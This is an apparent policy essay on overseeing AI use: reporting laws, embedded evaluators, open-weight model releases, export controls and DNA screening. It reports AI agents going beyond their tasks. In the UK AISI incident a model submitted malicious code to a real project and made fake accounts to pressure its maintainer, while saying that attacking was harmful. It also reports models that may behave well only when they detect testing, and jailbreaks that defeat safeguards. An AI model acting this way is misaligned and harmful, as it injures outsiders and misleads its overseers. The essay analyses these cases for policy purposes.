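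Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reviewing the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 77 working years, so an AI reviewer was practically necessary. But this made Claude the main check on its own behaviour, and a reviewer from the same family of models might share the faults it is looking for.

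The records showed what the models did much more clearly than why they did it. According to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic initially told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best explained by the configuration mistake and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked back that position. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything.

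A more troubling case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, where the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

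The institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. A developer that relied on asking the model about its values would have been wrongly reassured about how it would behave.

Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason for the decline, which may be better training or greater awareness of tests. The reason matters because a model that has only learned to recognise tests could still attack somebody in ordinary use.

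Kapoor and Narayanan seek a middle position between AI safety researchers, who have largely treated such incidents as a crisis of alignment, and the cybersecurity community. A regulator governing internal use can act without first choosing between the two sides, because an agent that breaks into a stranger's server has caused a reportable event whatever its aim. Why the agent did it matters more for deciding whether to keep using the model.

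### Reporting duties

Laws on frontier AI mostly apply when a developer releases a model, but several also cover internal use. The table follows Kwon and Casper's January 2026 interpretation of these laws.

| Law | What the regulator receives about internal use | Incident reports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments every quarter | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No register of the developers it covers |
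| New York's RAISE Act | The same summaries, and a register of large developers that they renew every two years | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No whistleblower protection |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A high-level description of the company's safety procedures | Serious incidents, even if the developer never releases the model | Detailed reports on a model only when it goes on the market |
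| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill from September 2025) | Code, training data and weights on request | None specifically for internal use | The regulator must already know whom to ask |

California and New York require developers to assess risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A company could reasonably judge this by hours of use, number of staff or how much it depends on the results, and get different answers. The EU's AI Act covers systems a company puts into service for its "own use", and one of its recitals suggests that building a general model into such a system counts as placing the model on the market. Kwon and Casper think the Act therefore covers most working internal models, although research systems have a narrow exemption and the boundaries are untested.

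Timing is a weakness in all the reporting rules. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then adjusts it every day in February, connecting it to new tools and training it on the company's code. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it has nothing new to report until the quarter ends. Under the European code, a company should reassess a model when its abilities change materially. This tracks changes in the model more closely than a fixed schedule does, but the company still decides which changes are material.

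A regulator also can't check what it receives, because the American laws require summaries but not the test results behind them. And a 15-day reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't found the incident, as with the one that went unnoticed in Anthropic's files from January to August.

These duties are still worth having. They require a company to produce an assessment, give the regulator a statement it can later compare with the facts, and create a penalty for lying. They work best when a company understands its models but would prefer not to disclose what it knows.

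### Audits and evaluators inside companies

An outside audit can test the company's account. In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot covering February 16 to March 16 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside them. Competing companies can evidently give the same evaluator access, at least for a month.

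An evaluator that sees internal evidence may not be free to publish it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any of it, but it removed nothing. Still, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples in the internal risk report that were missing from the public version. For the November assessment of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement of the redacted evidence.

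In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and the work has since begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. His precedent was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

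Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

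The comparison with banking is indeed generous to Anthropic, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But Gyges's conclusion seems too strong, because Anthropic discovered the January break-in while preparing transcripts for METR. An evaluator with no power to punish can still get a company to search its own files. Legal authority would make this more reliable, and public funding would make the evaluator more independent.

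Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a valuable role for outside evaluators but has a more basic worry that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has got ahead of the science. Auditors compare a company's claims with a standard, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. An embedded evaluator can check today whether a company kept its logs, ran the tests it promised and reported its incidents, but nobody can yet certify a model's aims.

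### Whistleblowers

Employees see things that don't appear in a quarterly summary. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on each investigation.

Legal protection doesn't remove the risk to a whistleblower's career, and the Californian definition leaves out staff in other roles who happen to notice something. Whistleblowers must also recognise that something is wrong, so they are most useful against concealment, theft cover-ups and managers who misuse a system, where at least one person knows what is going on. They are much less useful against a scheming model that has fooled the whole staff. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will be close enough to the work to notice problems.

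### Amodei's November proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law for frontier developers that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve its own successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

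The waiting period is the most direct attempt so far to regulate internal use. It would give people time to study a model before it influences its successor, although they would still need to know how to interpret the evidence. It also depends heavily on embedded evaluators, since nobody outside the organisation can see which model is writing the code for the next one. Quarterly reports would be too slow, because a wait of 60 to 90 days is at most one reporting quarter and the regulator might receive its summary just as the wait ended.

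If the best downloadable models are about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimates, a leading company that waited 60 to 90 days and made no other progress would lose half to three-quarters of its lead over developers who didn't wait. In practice it would lose less, because it could keep working with its older models. Even a smaller loss is a good reason for a company to want the rule to bind everyone, and for Amodei to pair the rule with talks with China and continued export controls.

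Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected to the September version on different grounds. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

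Both sides can cite Anthropic's record. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed a training delay at the company, which looks like a real sacrifice. But critics cited by Mowshowitz note that one of Anthropic's safety frameworks contains no binding rules on internal use, and that a leaked draft bill the company had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that the bill could have been handled better and defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

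### Secrecy, cost and incumbents

The objection from secrecy is partly commercial and partly about safety. Details of how a company trains and tests its models are valuable to competitors, and a regulator's copy could leak or become public under transparency laws. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's November assessment to remove information that could accelerate other developers. If faster AI progress is itself dangerous, publishing details that enable it would add to the danger. That is a reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't rule out showing it to a regulator with secure facilities. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear power and medicine already have such arrangements.

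Such a regulator needs staff who can understand what they see, and the companies they would inspect want to hire the same people. The EU's evaluation unit has a few dozen staff, so it could not keep someone permanently inside every frontier developer and also do its other work. Continuous logging and inspection would cost the companies money, although they already keep many of the records for their own purposes.

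The charge that regulation favours incumbents has some merit, because large companies can bear fixed costs more easily. Limiting the duties to frontier developers spares most start-ups, but a challenger would face them just as it began to catch up. Kwon and Casper discuss a threshold based on the total computing a company spends on running a model internally. This would be harder to game than a test of whether internal use is "extensive", but it would cover some harmless heavy users and miss a small team doing something dangerous with very little computing.

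## Models run on the user's own hardware

A company that uses its own model at least keeps logs, but when the person who wanted help with a virus runs a downloaded model at home, any logs are on their own computer, and they can delete them. The claim that nobody can monitor such use has four premises: anyone can copy the weights without limit, users don't go through a provider, they can remove the model's built-in safeguards, and the developer can't undo the release.

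### Copies, providers and recalls

The premise about copying is the easiest to confirm. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. They take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, so the whole model fits on an external hard disk, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

Developers can mark the weights so that somebody who finds a copy can tell which model it came from. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, compares this with fingerprinting in criminal forensics. People can get around the marks with some effort. A mark also helps only once an investigator has a copy to examine, and doesn't alert anyone that a copy is running.

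The premise about providers is true by definition, since local use means use without one. But someone else could in principle do the monitoring. A government could require monitoring software on private computers, or monitoring hardware in the chips themselves. Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from hardware as small as a laptop card, but these can be used only to distinguish training from other work, not to learn what a user asks. To catch the question about the virus, a monitor would have to read what people type on their own machines, and each owner would have ample opportunity to disable it. So "inherently blind" is slightly too strong. Local use is unobservable because private computers have no such monitor, and there are very good reasons not to install one.

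AISI notes that a developer that regrets releasing a model can slow its spread by stopping downloads, and can make it obsolete sooner by replacing it with a safer one. Most users will move to the newer model, but somebody who wants the dangerous one will keep it. When Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 in August, it acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

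An old model's hacking skills become less dangerous as companies fix the flaws it can find, but instructions for growing a virus stay useful for much longer.

### How long built-in safeguards last

Safeguards trained into the weights are harder to remove than a filter, which a user can switch off. Researchers have developed training methods meant to make a model resist tampering, but AISI reports that people can undo the current ones in minutes. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They don't expect any method to survive unlimited effort, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult.

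Some recent models have few safeguards to remove. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers found much the same with Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. It refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Safeguards also barely hindered the British government's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

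Filtering the training data protects a model for longer than adding defences after training. If a developer removes documents on dangerous biology before training, the model never learns what they contain, and anyone who wants it to have that knowledge must teach it from scratch. In research by AISI, the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. AISI doesn't express this as a length of time, but if those other defences last only minutes, ten times as long would still be only hours.

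Other results on filtering training data are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and one in which it didn't work for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes a whole scientific field, and less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Nobody yet knows whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filtered model can also still use documents it is given, so a user who already has the missing ones could supply them.

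The premise about safeguards is close to true for the models people can download today. That seems most likely to change in biology.

### Where outsiders can still see open-weight models in use

Much of the use of open-weight models is through companies that host them and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their own models, rather than on the user's own hardware. Prices are low. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. At such prices, someone with nothing to hide has little reason to buy hardware instead.

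A host can monitor its users in the same ways as any other provider. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, argues that the firms providing access are often in the best position to act. However, hosts are in a weaker position than the provider of a closed model because a user banned by one host can look for a less careful one.

The users who most need monitoring are also the most likely to run models on their own hardware, where hosts can't see them. Suppose 10% of ordinary users run models locally, and malicious users are five times as likely to do so. Hosts would then see nearly all use but miss half of the malicious users.

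Hardware also limits who can run a model themselves. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding all of Kimi K3 at once would take 44 of them. At just under $2,500 each, that is roughly $110,000 for the cards alone, though slower arrangements cost less. The price rules out most individuals, but not a criminal group with some money, and certainly not a state. Anyone who rents the hardware instead becomes visible to a cloud company, at least as a paying customer.

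Threats that need large numbers of AI agents are easier to see because they need a lot of hardware. If a private machine processes 1,000 tokens a second, input and output combined, an attack that uses 100 million tokens takes about 28 hours. Running a thousand such attacks at once would take a thousand such machines, which is roughly a data centre. An AI system that had escaped its developer and wanted to run many copies of itself would also need a lot of hardware. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is also in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

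Hardware limits how many agents a user can run, but this limit is weakening. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If that rate of improvement continued for three years, an operation that needs 1,000 machines today would need about 180.

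### The decision to release

Before a model's weights are published, one organisation holds them and can decline to share them. Nobody can withdraw them afterwards, so the release decision is the last chance to control access before the model is used, although a thief can bypass it, as can a rival that publishes something similar. For this reason, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* for going beyond a simple choice between open and closed.

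A developer making this decision needs to know what the model could do after someone removes its safeguards. Ordinary tests, in which evaluators ask questions and read the answers, don't show that. AISI considers audits with full access to the weights one of its two most important techniques, along with filtering the training data.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports the best-known test of this kind. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released 111 days earlier and rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these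 results contributed to its decision to publish the model.

OpenAI's testing is reasonable evidence about gpt-oss in August 2025. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the weights will still be available when people have better tools to use with them. OpenAI was also testing its own product, although a developer has the best access to the model and probably the most skill at getting it to perform.

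Comparing a new model only with existing open models can miss a gradual increase in danger. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one already available. Each could truthfully call its own contribution marginal, but the tenth model would be 63% more useful to an attacker than the original. Developers can avoid this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed danger level, as OpenAI did.

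Another option is staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. Some Chinese developers already do a short version of this, whether or not safety is the reason. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 before its weights were public, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3 in July 2026, with the weights due at the end of the month. Two weeks of hosted use is enough to find some surprising abilities, but it is much less likely to expose a malicious user, who can behave well until the download is available.

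A developer could also give the weights only to vetted researchers. This preserves some of the scientific benefit, but each recipient is another place the weights could leak from.

### How far behind open-weight models are

An ability is available only on monitored servers until an open-weight model matches it. Raschka (2026) measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

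Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. The lag in cybersecurity is longer, at 6 to 7 months, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate based on GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). For models that fit on one high-end gaming card, Epoch AI's latest estimate is 6 to 12 months, which dates from August 2025.

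| What the estimate compares | Lag | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general ability | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, general ability | 177 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Leading open-weight models, general ability, average since January | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
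| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
| Models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 | Epoch AI |

Part of the difference comes from when people measure the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day every day. If no better open-weight model appeared for 100 days, the lag would rise from 64 days to 164 and average 114, or nearly four months. Estimates of two months on release day, three months in December and four months on average can therefore be consistent with each other.

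The lag also depends on the subject. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Within cybersecurity, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of that kind. Still, open-weight models would plausibly do worse on long attacks, where a step they can't complete prevents all the later ones.

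Scores on public tests can also overstate a model's ability, because developers may train on the questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Small models are especially likely to do better on tests than in real work, so Epoch AI warns that the true lag for models on home computers may be longer than its figure.

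All these estimates use closed models that the public can try. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. An ability can therefore exist for longer than the estimates imply before it reaches users' own hardware, although for part of that time only the developer can see it.

The difference in ability that a lag represents also depends on how fast closed models are improving. Mozilla calculates that the length of task closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. This helps explain why AISI could put GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly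 less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Closed models had improved unusually quickly that spring.

### From Mythos Preview to a home computer

A restricted ability can spread quickly. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. By September, Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 comparable because it was also strong at building complete attacks, though they don't claim that the two models are equal.

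| Date | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected organisations | 0 |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards | 63 |
| August 14, 2026 | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3, with weights to follow | 129 |
| September 17, 2026 | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3, by then an open-weight model | 163 |

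For the public, the ability stayed on monitored servers for 129 to 163 days, or roughly four to five months. Barry's estimate is consistent with this. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say it counts back from October, and six to seven months before mid-October is between mid-March and mid-April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 is too large for an ordinary home computer, so the last step has to be a forecast. An older model provides a guide. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, and it scored 52 on the general index that Epoch AI used. On July 29, 2025, 236 days later, the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, which can run on a single gaming graphics card, scored 53. The two models were only roughly equivalent, because Qwen3 was slightly behind o1 on the three other measures in the same data. On one of these, a test of hard science questions, it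 scored 71 to o1's 75.

If small models catch up with Mythos Preview at the same speed, one would match it around November 29, 2026. Epoch AI's range of 6 to 12 months gives dates from October 2026 to April 2027. Both calculations use general ability, but open-weight models are two to three months further behind in cybersecurity. Adding those months gives December 2026 to July 2027. Even these later dates could be too early, because carrying out a long attack is harder for a small model than answering exam questions.

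Once defenders see an ability in a model on a company's servers, they have only months before people can run a model with that ability on their own hardware, where nobody can monitor it.

### The dispute over restricting release

People who oppose restrictions often argue that open-weight models add little to what attackers already have. Lambert (2026) took this position in the autumn in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He wrote that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the result would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month when he wrote this, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

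A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". On October 30, Lambert said he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He still thinks that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, the Firefox exploits that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 would work only if the attacker also got people to visit a malicious website.

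Anthropic warned in April that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such abilities spread. Its researchers now say that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do, but accept that the model can also help defenders.

The evidence can't settle this yet, partly because local use leaves no record for outsiders. If attackers had run GLM-5.3 on their own hardware in a tenth of the autumn's attacks, no company would have logs to prove it. So the lack of documented cases only weakly supports Lambert, and a rise in attacks doesn't show that open-weight models caused it. Lambert's argument is also about hacking, where defenders can repair software, and it doesn't easily apply to engineered viruses.

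Open-weight models have benefits that hosted ones can't fully provide. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and AISI's own transparency team uses them. Users can keep their data on their own machines and rely on a model that no provider will change or withdraw. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. Rules aimed at the most capable models could exempt projects like these, since neither needs a frontier model.

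However, defenders sometimes need capable models that they can run on their own hardware. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models, it first tried American frontier models, but their guardrails blocked the requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios.

The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 strengthened the argument for independence, because one letter from the US government had removed both models worldwide. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the next day, according to an article in Lawfare. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. But a free model can bring a different kind of dependence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China gives away the weights to sell the technology around them.

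Foreign releases are the biggest practical obstacle to restrictions in any one country. On Raschka's figures, an American ban on open releases wouldn't have lengthened the lag at all as of December 3, because the best open-weight model was Chinese. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing and American ones had continued, the lag would have grown from 93 days to at most 177. A longer delay would need agreement between the two countries, or something that slowed Chinese developers.

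Mozilla reports that the American government debated banning open models over the summer and decided against it. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels, like any other AI company. That seems a better starting point than exempting them, provided the duty applies before release, because developers can't monitor people they have no connection with.

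### What export controls can reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The stages between chips and use differ greatly in how well export controls can work there.

| Target | What an export control can do | Where it stops |
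|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Slow foreign developers before they have a model to publish | Chips they already have |
| Hosted access to a closed model | Make the provider cut off foreign users | The provider may not know who is foreign |
| Weights that a domestic developer hasn't published | Require a licence before the file leaves the country | Publication or theft |
| Weights published abroad | Restrict domestic companies that host or use them | Everyone else who has the file |
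| Copies on private machines | Nothing | – |

Even the controls that could work are legally unsettled. The June order prompted an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog about whether a provider "exports" anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. The Biden administration's rule on weights covered only closed models, as Just Security explains, and the November 2026 chip rule removed even that category. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends that any licensing scheme include speech protections regardless.

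Some form of licensing already seems to exist. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote in October that the administration hadn't published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Developers need to know whether a model is covered before they publish its weights, because they can't take the weights back afterwards.

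Controls on chips and hosted access can still affect open-weight models indirectly, because a developer with fewer chips or less access to stronger models' answers may take longer to catch up. According to another Just Security article, export controls can gain time but probably can't determine who leads in AI when open releases have spread innovation so widely. A few extra months help a defender who needs to repair software, but they make no difference to the person at home who has already downloaded a model good enough to help with the virus.

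## Catching hidden use at a later step

A person at home may have a capable model that nobody can monitor, but to make a virus they still need genetic material, equipment and time in a laboratory, and they have to get at least some of these from other people. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call the steps between having an ability and causing harm with it the "misuse chain".

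The chain begins with capabilities, which include everything the person needs, whether or not it involves AI. The person then carries out the misuse, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. A government or company can restrict the capabilities, limit the harm while it spreads, or respond afterwards by punishing the offender or changing the rules. In 2019, for example, a student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send the state of Idaho 1,001 comments on its Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them where they had come from. Partly in response, the federal government's website for public comments added tests to keep out bots.

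Sometimes only the AI step is hidden. In 2021 two researchers reversed the settings of a drug-discovery program so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, the program, running on a 2015 MacBook, had listed more than 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. No outsider could have noticed this, but to poison anyone with one of these molecules, somebody would first have to make it, which takes chemicals and perhaps the services of a synthesis company. Anderljung and Hazell think that checks on those suppliers probably matter more than limits on the software. Export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention already restrict chemicals more than information.

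### What a later check gains and loses

Someone who observes a later step usually has better evidence. A question about breaking into a network could come from an attacker or from the network's own security staff, but there are few innocent reasons to copy files from a stranger's network.

Anderljung and Hazell express this advantage as a ratio of the harm an intervention prevents to the benefit it destroys. It is the product of three factors:

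- the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use;
- the share of misuses the intervention catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it wrongly catches;
- how much it reduces the harm of a misuse it catches, divided by how much it reduces the benefit of a legitimate use it catches.

Suppose one request in a million is malicious and does 100,000 times as much harm as a harmless request does good. The first factor is then 0.1. A chatbot filter that stops 90% of malicious requests and 3% of harmless ones has a second factor of 30. If stopping a request prevents all the harm or good it would have done, the third factor is one, and the harm the filter prevents is three times the benefit it destroys. Now suppose a check on purchases faces the same mix of people and stops 60% of the malicious ones and 0.1% of the rest. Its second factor is 600, so if the other two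 factors are unchanged, the harm it prevents is 60 times the benefit it destroys.

The purchase check looks much better by this ratio, but it lets through four times as many attackers as the filter. A check that stopped 1% of attackers and one harmless customer in 100,000 would have a ratio of 1,000 and be almost useless. The ratio helps a government decide whether a check is worthwhile, but when one missed attacker could start a pandemic, the government also has to consider how many attackers the check misses.

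### Screening orders for DNA

Many biologists order DNA online. They send a company a sequence, which is a string of letters, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe this as the key chokepoint for biological misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. (DNA and RNA are both nucleic acids.)

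Suppliers that screen orders check the customer's identity and whether the customer has a legitimate use for the material. They also run software that compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A match doesn't prove bad intent, since vaccine researchers need such sequences too. The supplier can ask for more information, fill the order, refuse it or refer it to the authorities.

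Screening therefore catches some of what a chatbot filter misses. The filter may have only a question and whatever the user says about themselves, whereas the supplier has a customer who wants a physical package delivered somewhere. Screening also applies whether the customer got help from a monitored chatbot, a downloaded model or a textbook.

American DNA screening was voluntary for many years. The government published guidance in 2010 and made screening a condition of federal research funding in a 2024 framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit.

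| | Status in December 2026 | Who has to comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Anyone with federal life-science funding, who may buy only from certified suppliers | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility for more |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024; ministers are considering a law | Nobody, though the guidance addresses all users and suppliers | None |
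| European Union | A proposal from December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | Up to 5% of worldwide yearly revenue |

Under the American policy, a certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of a genetic sequence. It must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, so universities have a strong reason to control what their staff buy.

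The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Because customers no longer have to send each sequence to a supplier, these machines could let them avoid DNA screening, much as open-weight models let users avoid chatbot monitoring. New machines will have to block any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

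British guidance describes similar checks. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated information every 18 months. Customers should flag any sequences of concern in their orders and show why they need them. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* describes the guidance as supporting existing law, and a supplier that ignores it breaks no screening rule. Ministers have considered making screening a legal duty, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

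The European proposal would go furthest because it doesn't depend on who funds the customer, but it is still only a proposal. Health ministers held their first policy debate on it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) cites a RAND Europe estimate that compulsory screening would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million for voluntary measures. The totals depend on guesses about very rare disasters, but a 24-fold difference is large enough to take seriously.

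### How well screening works

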